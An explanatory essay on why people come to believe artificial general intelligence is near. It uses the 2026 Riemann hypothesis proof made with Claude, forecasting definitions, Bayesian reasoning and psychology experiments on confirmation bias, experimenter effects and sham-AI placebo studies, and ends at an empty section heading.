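# Why people are convinced that intelligent machines are near: how expectation and belief shape the interpretation of AI demonstrations

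## What the conviction is and how it can be judged

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Since the 1950s, researchers, journalists, investors and ordinary users have repeatedly become convinced that it was near, often after a demonstration in which a machine did something that only people had done before. Some viewers concluded that machines would soon match the rest of human ability. Others answered that the machine had done something narrower than it seemed, or that people had helped it more than viewers knew. Many of the early predictions failed, but Todd found in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that most of the recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress.

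The latest case began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Expectations were already high. A day earlier, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, had reported experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. A week after the proof, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) took up the old idea of a "Singularity", a point at which technology outruns human affairs. The article conceded that people still set the research agenda, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*,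 expected people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking they do.

The dispute started just as quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Marcus pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months and had relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over years. Medicine and business have no comparable tools. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, a success that did not extend to much else.

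Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, drew the opposite lesson. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky argued that for three decades people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. The methods behind the proof should work for anything that has a definite test, including making better AI.

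Both men accept the proof but differ over what it is evidence for, and Alpöge's account partly supports each of them. He directed the work toward combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right situation in which to apply them. Claude then, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's point about human guidance is weaker as a claim about AI mathematics in general, because most of the results OpenAI had published in October came from a single prompt, according to *Quanta Magazine* (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

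### How the definition moves the date

A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and it depends heavily on what the forecaster means by AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work in many different fields. In large surveys, AI researchers instead estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That condition is much harder to meet, because a single task that machines can't do better and more cheaply is enough to postpone the date.

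In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform people at every task, an even chance of arriving by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", meaning all occupations, the median date was 2116. This 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to take over every occupation. Answers to such surveys evidently depend partly on what the wording brings to mind.

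In early 2026, the forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was about 2033. The site needs checkable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues note that this narrows the target and probably makes the forecast date earlier. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports a suggestion by Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, on the grounds that Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers. Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the models, and these definitions can easily come to include whatever a company's newest model does best.

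| What has to arrive | Whose estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "A kind of AGI", judged by skill at coding | Anthropic's president, in *Pathways to AGI* | Perhaps already here |
| AGI under Metaculus's criteria | Metaculus users, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | About 2033 |
| HLMI | AI researchers, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | 2116 |

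Only the last two rows come from the same survey, so some of the spread between the others reflects who answered and when.

Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In American factories, electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across whole sectors. Software can spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

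A demonstration is anything that shows what an AI system can do, such as a staged event, a video, a published example, a solved problem or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems). It gives direct evidence of whether a capability exists, but much less direct evidence about the later stages. Clearer definitions would therefore resolve some of the disagreement, but not all. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different timelines.

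### What AI can do in December 2026

Some recent evidence supports the belief that AGI is near. On 21 November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's 17 million lines of code as a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved exactly the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checking programs accepted it. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). On 6 October it published a large collection of manuscripts, each of which solved a well-known open problem, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). In software, METR, a nonprofit that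 tests AI systems, estimated that as early as March Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert 12 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The uncertainty was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because few of the test's tasks were still too hard for the model. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. But METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

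### How far a demonstration should move a belief

Two people can disagree after a demonstration because they disagreed before it, or because they read it differently. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, keeps these apart:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is how probable someone thought the claim was before seeing the evidence, expressed here as odds. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

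Suppose two people watch a demonstration. Beforehand, a doubter gives AGI a 10% chance of being near, or odds of 1 to 9, and a believer gives it a 60% chance, or odds of 6 to 4. Both judge the demonstration to be three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, so each multiplies their odds by three. The doubter's odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, and the believer's become 18 to 4, about 82%.

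Neither has made a mistake. They started from different estimates, but both moved in the same direction and gave the evidence the same weight. The gap between them still grew from 50 percentage points to 57, so a widening gap does not prove bias. With enough evidence, their estimates would end up close together. Three more demonstrations of equal strength would raise the doubter's estimate to 50%, then 75%, then 90%, provided that each showed something new rather than repeating the first in another form.

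Now suppose each viewer's prior belief affects how they interpret the demonstration. The believer, who already expects AGI, judges the demonstration six times likelier if AGI is near than if it is not, and becomes 90% confident that it is near. The doubter, who is sure there must be a trick or a narrow explanation, judges the demonstration equally likely either way, a ratio of 1, and stays at 10%. Both are biased, because each has counted the prior twice, once as the starting point and again when weighing the evidence. The doubter's error also lasts longer, because a person who gives every demonstration a ratio of 1 will stay at 10% whatever machines do.

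Ratios of 6 and 1 can both be reasonable. A viewer who knows that an engineer steered the robot by remote control is right to use a ratio near 1, and one who knows that the system had never met such a task before may be right to go above 3. But the reason should be one the viewer would also accept if they held the opposite view about AGI. One way to check a ratio is to work out what a failure would have meant. If a success has a 60% chance when AGI is near and a 20% chance when it is not, the ratio for success is 3, and the ratio for failure is 40% divided by 80%, or one half. A believer who put the probability that AGI is near at 60% would then have had to lower it to about 43% had the machine failed. Someone who would not have lowered their estimate after a failure is not justified in raising it by the full amount after a success.

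A prior may also properly affect whether a viewer believes that a performance took place. An unverified video of an astonishing feat deserves more suspicion than a video of an ordinary one, and people differ over what is astonishing. Independent checks remove this reason for doubt, as they did within a day for the Riemann proof. Marcus and Yudkowsky still disagreed about the ratio, which depends on the factual question of how far success on problems with checkable answers carries over to work without them. METR's mixed results bear directly on that question. For now they give Marcus some support on judgement and taste, but they are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose argument concerned only what can be tested. The ratio also depends on how intelligent machines are defined. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence for machines that can do research in mathematics than for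 HLMI, which has to do every task.

People easily confuse how surprising a result is with how strong it is as evidence. Shortly before the announcement, Metaculus users did not expect a proof of the hypothesis until around 2035. A viewer might have given a proof in 2026 a 3% chance if AGI is near and a 1% chance if it is not. The proof would startle this viewer either way, but it is only three times as likely if AGI is near.

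The same arithmetic can show, from a change of opinion, how strong people must have thought the evidence was. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets, where people bet on events, had raised the chance of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 from 5% to over 50% in about a week. (P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Such a jump implies a ratio of at least 19. Mowshowitz called it an overreaction, though he also thought that 5% had been too low. The Riemann proof was also not the only news, since the same ten days brought proofs on algebraic complexity, a subject close to P versus NP.

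Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace people's priors to beliefs about history more than to knowledge of the technology. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the boldest example of a transformationalist. He grants that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but holds that each builds on the last and rises more steeply, so overall progress keeps accelerating and reaches the Singularity in the mid-2040s. People who accept this view come to every demonstration with a high prior, while those who think the next levelling-off may last for decades come with a low one, and no single demonstration can decide between the two views.

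Psychologists have names for three ways people misread a demonstration. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Both viewers in the second version of the example show it. Motivated reasoning is steered by the conclusion a person wants, which may differ from the one they expect. For example, an illustrator who dreads being replaced may look for reasons to dismiss a demonstration while privately believing it. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as understanding or intention to something that is not human. It acts earlier than the other two, by changing what viewers think they have seen. Alpöge wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" towards the end of the proof. Whether or not he meant this as more than a figure of speech, it does not affect the proof, which the checking programs accepted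 line by line.

### Why the cause of a belief does not settle its truth

Showing that a bias led someone to a belief does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of how someone came to hold it the genetic fallacy. Fisher and Severini collect several explanations of why people hold their views in the related debate over whether advanced AI will be good or bad for humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses the pessimists as naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to an authoritarian-friendly political ideology. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". All of these explanations could be correct without settling how AI will affect humanity.

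Explaining why someone believes that AGI is near can show how much weight others should give that belief. If the person would have believed it whatever the evidence, their belief gives nobody else a reason to agree. The belief may still be true, just as a room may be at 20 degrees when its thermometer is stuck at 20, so showing that it is false takes evidence about machines.

The rule applies to believers and doubters alike. Alpöge works for a company that gains from excitement about its models, and he discussed the timing of his announcement with its leadership. That was a good reason to want the proof checked, but not to doubt it once outsiders had checked it. Marcus has a public record to defend, and his essay cites his own 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He therefore has a motive to find the proof narrow, but the proof may still be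 narrow. Testing the same methods on work that no program can check would help settle the question.

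## Laboratory experiments on how prior belief shapes the reading of evidence

The believer and the doubter in the worked example are invented, but psychologists have spent decades testing whether real people let their priors distort evidence in the same way. Most of these experiments used number puzzles, laboratory animals or political arguments. Prior belief matters even before people weigh the evidence, because it affects which evidence they look for and can change the behaviour they are trying to observe.

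### Testing only what fits

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, showed 29 psychology undergraduates the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule. The rule, which they had to discover, was "three numbers in increasing order". The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. They had up to 45 minutes and were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

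Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one student never announced one. Nine of the 22 went on to announce at least one more wrong rule.

One 19-year-old's record shows how this happened. She tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All four fitted, so she announced that each number is two more than the last. When Wason said no, she tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. Her next two announcements were also versions of "equal steps". She found the answer after 17 minutes, when she tried a set that her rule excluded, 1 4 9, and it fitted.

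Most students did not run that kind of test before their first announcement. Of the 22 who first announced a wrong rule, 15 had not tried any set that clashed with the reasons they had given. These 22 students tried an average of 3.7 sets before announcing, while the six successful students tried an average of eight. In 16 of 31 cases, the first set a student tried after hearing that a rule was wrong still fitted that rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, which reminded Wason of people who blame the failure of a magic spell on its pronunciation.

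The puzzle is harder than it looks, though, because almost every natural guess, such as "consecutive even numbers", is a special case of the true rule. Any set that fits the guess therefore also fits the rule and cannot expose the mistake. Testing examples of one's own guess would have worked with a different rule. If the rule had been "going up in twos" and a student had guessed "increasing", trying 1 4 9 would have shown at once that the guess was wrong. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* uses experiments of this kind to argue for explanations other than confirmation bias. Wason noted that ordinary number puzzles have only one right continuation, which may have led students to expect the same here. Trying examples of one's own guess is therefore a reasonable way to start. The students' mistake was to become highly confident without trying anything else.

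A person who thinks that a chatbot understands arithmetic makes the same mistake if they test it only on sums from textbooks. Correct answers would fit that belief, but the program would also give them if it had memorised the textbooks.

### Clever Hans and the experimenter's expectations

A test can also mislead because the person running it supplies the answer. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse named Hans to large crowds throughout Germany. People believed that Hans could add, divide, work with fractions, tell the time and spell, answering by tapping a hoof (Horse Journals, *Clever Hans*). Von Osten never charged admission, so he had no obvious reason to cheat. Hans also answered people who had never worked with him. Sceptics who saw him were quickly convinced (Distributed Proofreaders, *Clever Hans*, 2017). The psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled a commission of 13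 people, including experts in veterinary science and animal behaviour, which found no trickery (Horse Journals, *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*).

The commission was right that nobody was cheating, but that did not show that Hans could do arithmetic. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst tested a different explanation, that Hans was getting the answers from the people who asked the questions. At the public shows, the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so both explanations predicted that Hans would answer correctly. Each correct answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the two explanations, however many people saw it.

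Pfungst tested Hans under conditions where the two explanations predicted different results. A horse that could calculate should do equally well when the questioner did not know the answer, and should not need to see the questioner. Hans failed in both situations. Horse Journals gives his score as 89% when von Osten knew the answer and the horse could see him, and 6% when von Osten did not know it. These figures are second-hand and do not separate the effect of what the questioner knew from the effect of what the horse could see, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its exact size. The questioners made small involuntary movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans was remarkably good at noticing these movements and stopping.

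Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat*, looked for a similar unconscious influence in the laboratory. Students on a psychology course trained rats to run through a maze. Some believed that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The rats did not actually differ in breeding, but the students with the "bright" rats reported significantly faster learning. They may have handled those rats better, so that the animals really did learn faster, or they may have timed them more generously; the reported times alone cannot show which. Either way, a reader who did not know about the deception would have concluded that the breeding had worked.

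Expectations do not always have this effect. In another of Rosenthal and Fode's tasks, experimenters heard what average rating they would probably obtain, then asked people to rate how successful the faces in photographs looked, on a scale from −10 to +10. In *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, Chow (1994) had three groups repeat the task under two different expectations and found no sign that the expectations mattered. That result does not bear directly on the rat experiment, but it means that the influence of expectation has to be shown for each kind of task. Researchers can avoid this influence by blinding a test, so that the people who run it do not know which result to expect.

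### Judging the same evidence differently

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people with opposite views the same evidence (*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, 1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better method.

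Both groups rated how well each study had been carried out, on a scale from −8 to +8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of +1.5 and the other study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge the same evidence as stronger when it supports one's own view.

The students first saw only a short statement of each study's result, and both groups became more favourable to the death penalty after the result that supported deterrence and less favourable after the result that went against it. They then read about the studies' methods, along with criticisms and replies. After that, supporters reported that even the study against deterrence had left them 0.7 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported that the study for deterrence had left them 0.9 points more against it. The extra detail had given both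 groups material for explaining away the result they disliked. Consistent with this, their written comments dwelt on the flaws of the studies that contradicted their views.

Lord and colleagues accepted that people should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts well-founded beliefs, and gave reports of herbal cures for cancer as an example. They objected that the students used their existing beliefs to dismiss a study and then treated the remaining evidence as new support for those same beliefs.

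These results could occur even if nobody wanted the death penalty to work. Ziva Kunda set out the theory of motivated reasoning in a 1990 article, but its effects are hard to separate from those of expectation alone in experiments. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes an experiment in which people read two conflicting studies on whether coffee causes a disease. Those who drank no coffee became more convinced that it did, while heavy drinkers did not change their minds. The heavy drinkers had an obvious reason to want coffee to be safe, but they may also have started with different beliefs about it.

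The death penalty results have replicated well when researchers kept the experiment's original form. In 2014, Guess and Coppock ran it online with 118 people and nearly identical materials (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2020).

| Average result | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much better conducted the pro-deterrence study seemed | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
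| How much more convincing it seemed | +3.2 | −2.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 |
| Change people reported in their support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

The first two rows, 35 years apart, show the same pattern of biased assimilation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation across four studies. *Seeing the same evidence differently*, published in *Political Psychology* in June 2026, treats the effect as well established for judgements of both experts and their findings.

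The last row needs more caution, because it records how much people *said* they had changed. A person who still holds a view after hearing an argument against it may feel surer of it and report a shift, yet give the same answer as before when asked the original question again. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's answers before and after the evidence has found the two sides moving further apart. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that mixed evidence pushes some people from moderate to extreme views, but not often. They also suspected that thinking about the topic, rather than the content of the evidence, changed people's answers.

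### Whether evidence pushes people further apart

The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group. Every student saw one study on each side, so it could not show what the same students would have thought after seeing different evidence. Guess and Coppock provided that comparison in three large experiments by randomly assigning people to see different evidence. If evidence usually backfires, people who see a strong case against their view should end up holding it more firmly than similar people who do not see it.

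The first experiment took place in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had less gun violence, some saw graphs in which those states had more, and some saw no graphs. Among people who already favoured stricter laws, the graphs linking them to more violence reduced support for such laws by about seven percentage points. A broader measure that combined several questions about gun policy barely changed.

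In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage. Supporters who saw two videos in favour of an increase wanted an hourly minimum about $1.40 higher than supporters who saw one video from each side. Among opponents, the difference was about $0.60. Two videos against an increase lowered the minimum people wanted by $1.70 among supporters and $0.70 among opponents, again compared with one video from each side.

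The third experiment tested views on the death penalty again, using the 1979 materials with 686 people. (The numbers of participants in the last two experiments come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, whose small corrections leave the conclusions unchanged.) On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence ended up about one point higher among people who read two studies finding it than among people who read two studies finding the opposite. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the penalty. Support for the penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents, so many people changed their minds about deterrence but not about the policy.

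Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. Each experiment produced eight estimates from the same participants, so the estimates are not independent, and only 11 were clearly distinguishable from zero. Even so, if backlash were common, it should have appeared somewhere. Averages can hide a few people who react against the evidence. Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that people may behave differently in a heated argument, or avoid unwelcome evidence altogether when nobody is paying them to read it.

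These results are compatible with biased assimilation, because a person can think a study is poor and still move slightly towards its conclusion. In the earlier example, a doubter who gives a demonstration a likelihood ratio of 1.5 judges it more harshly than a believer who gives it 3, but both move in the same direction. A doubter who gives every demonstration a ratio of 1, and so never moves, would be unusual among the people in these experiments, at least on questions of fact.

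### When opposite conclusions are reasonable

Evidence occasionally pushes people in opposite directions, and this can happen without any bias. Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. Each reasons correctly from what they believe about the players.

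Jern and colleagues show how something similar could have happened in the 1979 experiment. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but also thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that a study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct answer when the experts are right, but that when they are wrong, their bias makes it equally likely to come out either way.

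Alice then reads one study on each side. If the experts are right, the chance of getting those two results is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably reject deterrence, she also takes the conflict as evidence that deterrence is real, and by Bayes' theorem her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob, whose beliefs are the mirror image of hers, falls from 20% to about 12%, so the two end up further apart even though they read the same studies and agree on how studies work.

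Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results cannot rule out that the students reasoned this way. To test whether people can, they gave 417 people online a medical puzzle with no political content. A patient had one of four diseases, which were divided into two classes of two, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class was more likely and then saw two contradictory test results.

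In one version, one test result named a very common disease in the class that the chart favoured, and the other named a very rare disease in the other class. The sensible response is to treat the rare-disease result as an error and become *more* certain. Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose test results named only the class. When the results should have made people *less* certain, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of the control group. Many participants still gave the wrong response, and Jern and colleagues describe the support for their theory as "qualified". But participants did adjust to the information in the chart, which a simple habit of defending their first answer would not explain.

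Jern and colleagues also discuss an experiment closer to disputes about technology. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is dangerous. Both reactions can be reasonable, because someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable can see successful containment as good news, while someone who thinks a safe plant should not break down at all can see the same event as bad news. To settle their disagreement, the two groups would have to discuss how often safe plants break down. Further descriptions of the accident would not help much.

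Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that unbiased people's beliefs can move apart in this way. But Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, people's beliefs cannot rationally move apart in a way they could have predicted, whatever their background beliefs. If Alice knew in advance that the next pair of studies would make her more confident, she should already be more confident.

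Her own numbers show why. Two studies that both found deterrence would have raised her confidence to about 96%, and two that both found none would have cut it to about 54%. Her confidence after each of the three possible results, weighted by how likely she thought that result was, averages exactly 80%, which is where she started. The mixed studies raised her confidence, but there had been a real risk that it would fall. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and defends some predictable polarisation as rational, so philosophers have not settled where the limit lies.

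### From the laboratory to beliefs about AI

Believers and doubters about AI are open to the same errors. Either may test a model only on tasks that are likely to give the result they expect. A user who rewords a question until the answer comes out right may be supplying part of the answer, as von Osten did for Hans. Pfungst's method also applies to AI. Someone who does not know the answer asks the question, and the experimenter checks whether the model still gets it right.

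How strongly prior belief affects views about AI is much less certain. Most of the participants were students or paid volunteers who solved abstract puzzles or read about issues on which many of them had held firm views for years. Fewer people have political commitments tied to when AGI will arrive, so their views about it could be easier to change. But the students in 1979 could read about each study's methods and its critics' objections, while people who watch a short video of a robot usually can't, which leaves them more room to fill the gaps with what they expect. Because these differences could have opposite effects, the influence of prior belief has to be measured with people who are using or judging AI.

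## Experiments on what people expect from AI and what it delivers

Researchers can separate what people expect of AI from what it does for them by telling participants that an AI is helping when there is none. The sham AI works like a sugar pill in a drug trial, so any benefit that people get from it, or think they get, must come from what they believe about it.

### Imaginary help with word puzzles

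Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two online experiments in which participants had 45 seconds to unscramble each set of letters into an English word. In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty of their puzzles. They told a second group that the system would set easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. They told a third that an AI would watch them through their webcams, estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and choose puzzles to suit. Everyone actually solved the same 20 puzzles in random order. The researchers recruited 369 people and analysed the results of 255, after excluding those who had misunderstood the instructions or hardly tried.

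People who thought the puzzles would respond to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without help, and afterwards they still believed they had. The webcam story did not clearly raise expectations. Neither story changed the results. The group without help and the group with the mistake-based system each solved 71% of the puzzles, and the webcam group solved 68%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet both groups with a sham system agreed more strongly than the others that the puzzles had adapted well. The webcam group also reported that the puzzles had followed their stress levels.

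In the second experiment, each participant solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI and 40 without it, and half started with the AI. Of 100 recruits, 75 remained in the analysis. Before each set, participants predicted how many puzzles they would solve, averaging 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 in both cases. Kosch and colleagues calculated that these scores were 7.7 times as probable if the sham AI made no difference as if it did, which is fairly strong evidence that it had no effect. After finishing, participants still rated their performance with the AI more highly.

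These people predicted their scores with the sham AI almost exactly, so it did not make them overconfident about those scores. But they underestimated how well they would do alone, and so overestimated the difference the AI made. A person can only judge that difference by imagining how the same work would have gone without help.

People who expected more from the AI tended to score better with it than without it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues took this as partial support for the idea that expectation improves performance. Practice could also explain the correlation, because people who used the AI in the second half of the experiment may have both expected more and scored higher.

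People's high expectations of a supposed AI system do not always last once they have used it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who thought AI was assisting an ordinary computer mouse expected to perform better, but they performed no better and did not rate their performance more highly afterwards. The paper suggests familiarity as a possible reason. Most people know how a mouse normally feels, but few know how many scrambled words they can usually solve.

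### Warnings that barely lowered expectations

If a flattering description of an AI raises expectations, an unflattering one should lower them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested this in a laboratory with 66 people and analysed the data from 64. A letter appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it had been. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI measure their stress and adjust the pace of the task. Participants did the task 400 times, and a notice told them that the AI was active for half of the trials and inactive for the other half.

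About half of the participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The others read that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable and risky. The two groups' expectations hardly differed. Participants estimated their scores both before and after the task. Averaged across both times, they estimated about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it.

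This time people also performed slightly better when they thought the sham AI was active. They responded in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 when they thought it was inactive. After adjusting for the order of the two halves of the experiment, the estimated gain was about 8 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 12. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 90.1%, which only just passed the researchers' threshold for a real effect. Practice made a bigger difference to speed, with people responding 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

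It is also unclear whether belief in the AI caused the gain. When the researchers revealed the deception and asked participants whether they had believed in the AI, ten said they had not and another 27 said they had been partly suspicious. These doubters gained no less than the others. If belief had caused the gain, they should have gained less, unless some of them had believed in the AI and did not want to admit it. Kosch and colleagues also found no gain in either of their experiments, so the evidence that believing in AI help improves performance is weak, though there is much stronger evidence that people expect such help.

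Kloft and colleagues then tested whether people had skimmed the warning. In an online follow-up, all 90 participants in the analysis read the negative description. Some could continue whether or not they understood it, while others first had to answer questions about it correctly. The first group rated their expected performance with the AI at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no difference, and expected about 20 more correct answers with it than without it. The second group gave a rating of 4.6 and expected only about three more correct answers, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. Making sure people understood the warning therefore lowered their expectations somewhat, but they still did not expect the AI to make them perform worse.

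Judging by their written reasons, participants were optimistic because they already thought well of AI. About half of the 180 comments described AI as a capable tool or a helpful assistant, and only 13 expressed distrust. One participant reasoned that AI models improve people's performance, so "I have no doubt that this one will do the same". Experience with other AI systems is a fair reason to expect help from a new one, but participants should have given more weight to the description of this particular system, which came from the people running the test. The experiment did not include a machine that wasn't called AI, so people may be just as hopeful about any new device that is said to adapt to them.

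### One chatbot with three introductions

Descriptions can have larger effects when the system responds to its user. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had 310 participants talk with a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour and then rate it. Beforehand, they told some participants that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, some that it had no motives, and some that it would try to manipulate them. Half of each group talked to a program based on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot from the 1960s.

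MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who were told the chatbot cared came to see it as caring, and 79% of those told it had no motives saw it as neutral. Only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed this. As in the letter experiment, the unfavourable description was less persuasive than the favourable one. People who were told the chatbot cared also rated its advice higher, although all three groups used the same programs.

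These people's expectations affected the chatbot's replies as well as how they interpreted them. Those who expected a caring chatbot wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer in response. The opposite happened with people who expected manipulation, and the gap widened as the conversations went on. A user who called the chatbot kind may therefore have described the conversation accurately, but the user had helped to make the replies kind. Rosenthal and Fode's students may have influenced their rats similarly, by handling the supposedly bright ones better.

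Users mistakenly treat the chatbot's friendliness as independent confirmation of the introduction. A friendly reply is much weaker evidence when the user's own tone prompted it than when it follows a hostile or neutral message. The effects were also stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so the technology mattered as well as the introduction. More capable chatbots can adapt their replies to more of what the user writes, which may give users more apparent confirmation of a false first impression.

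### Predictions credited to AI and to the stars

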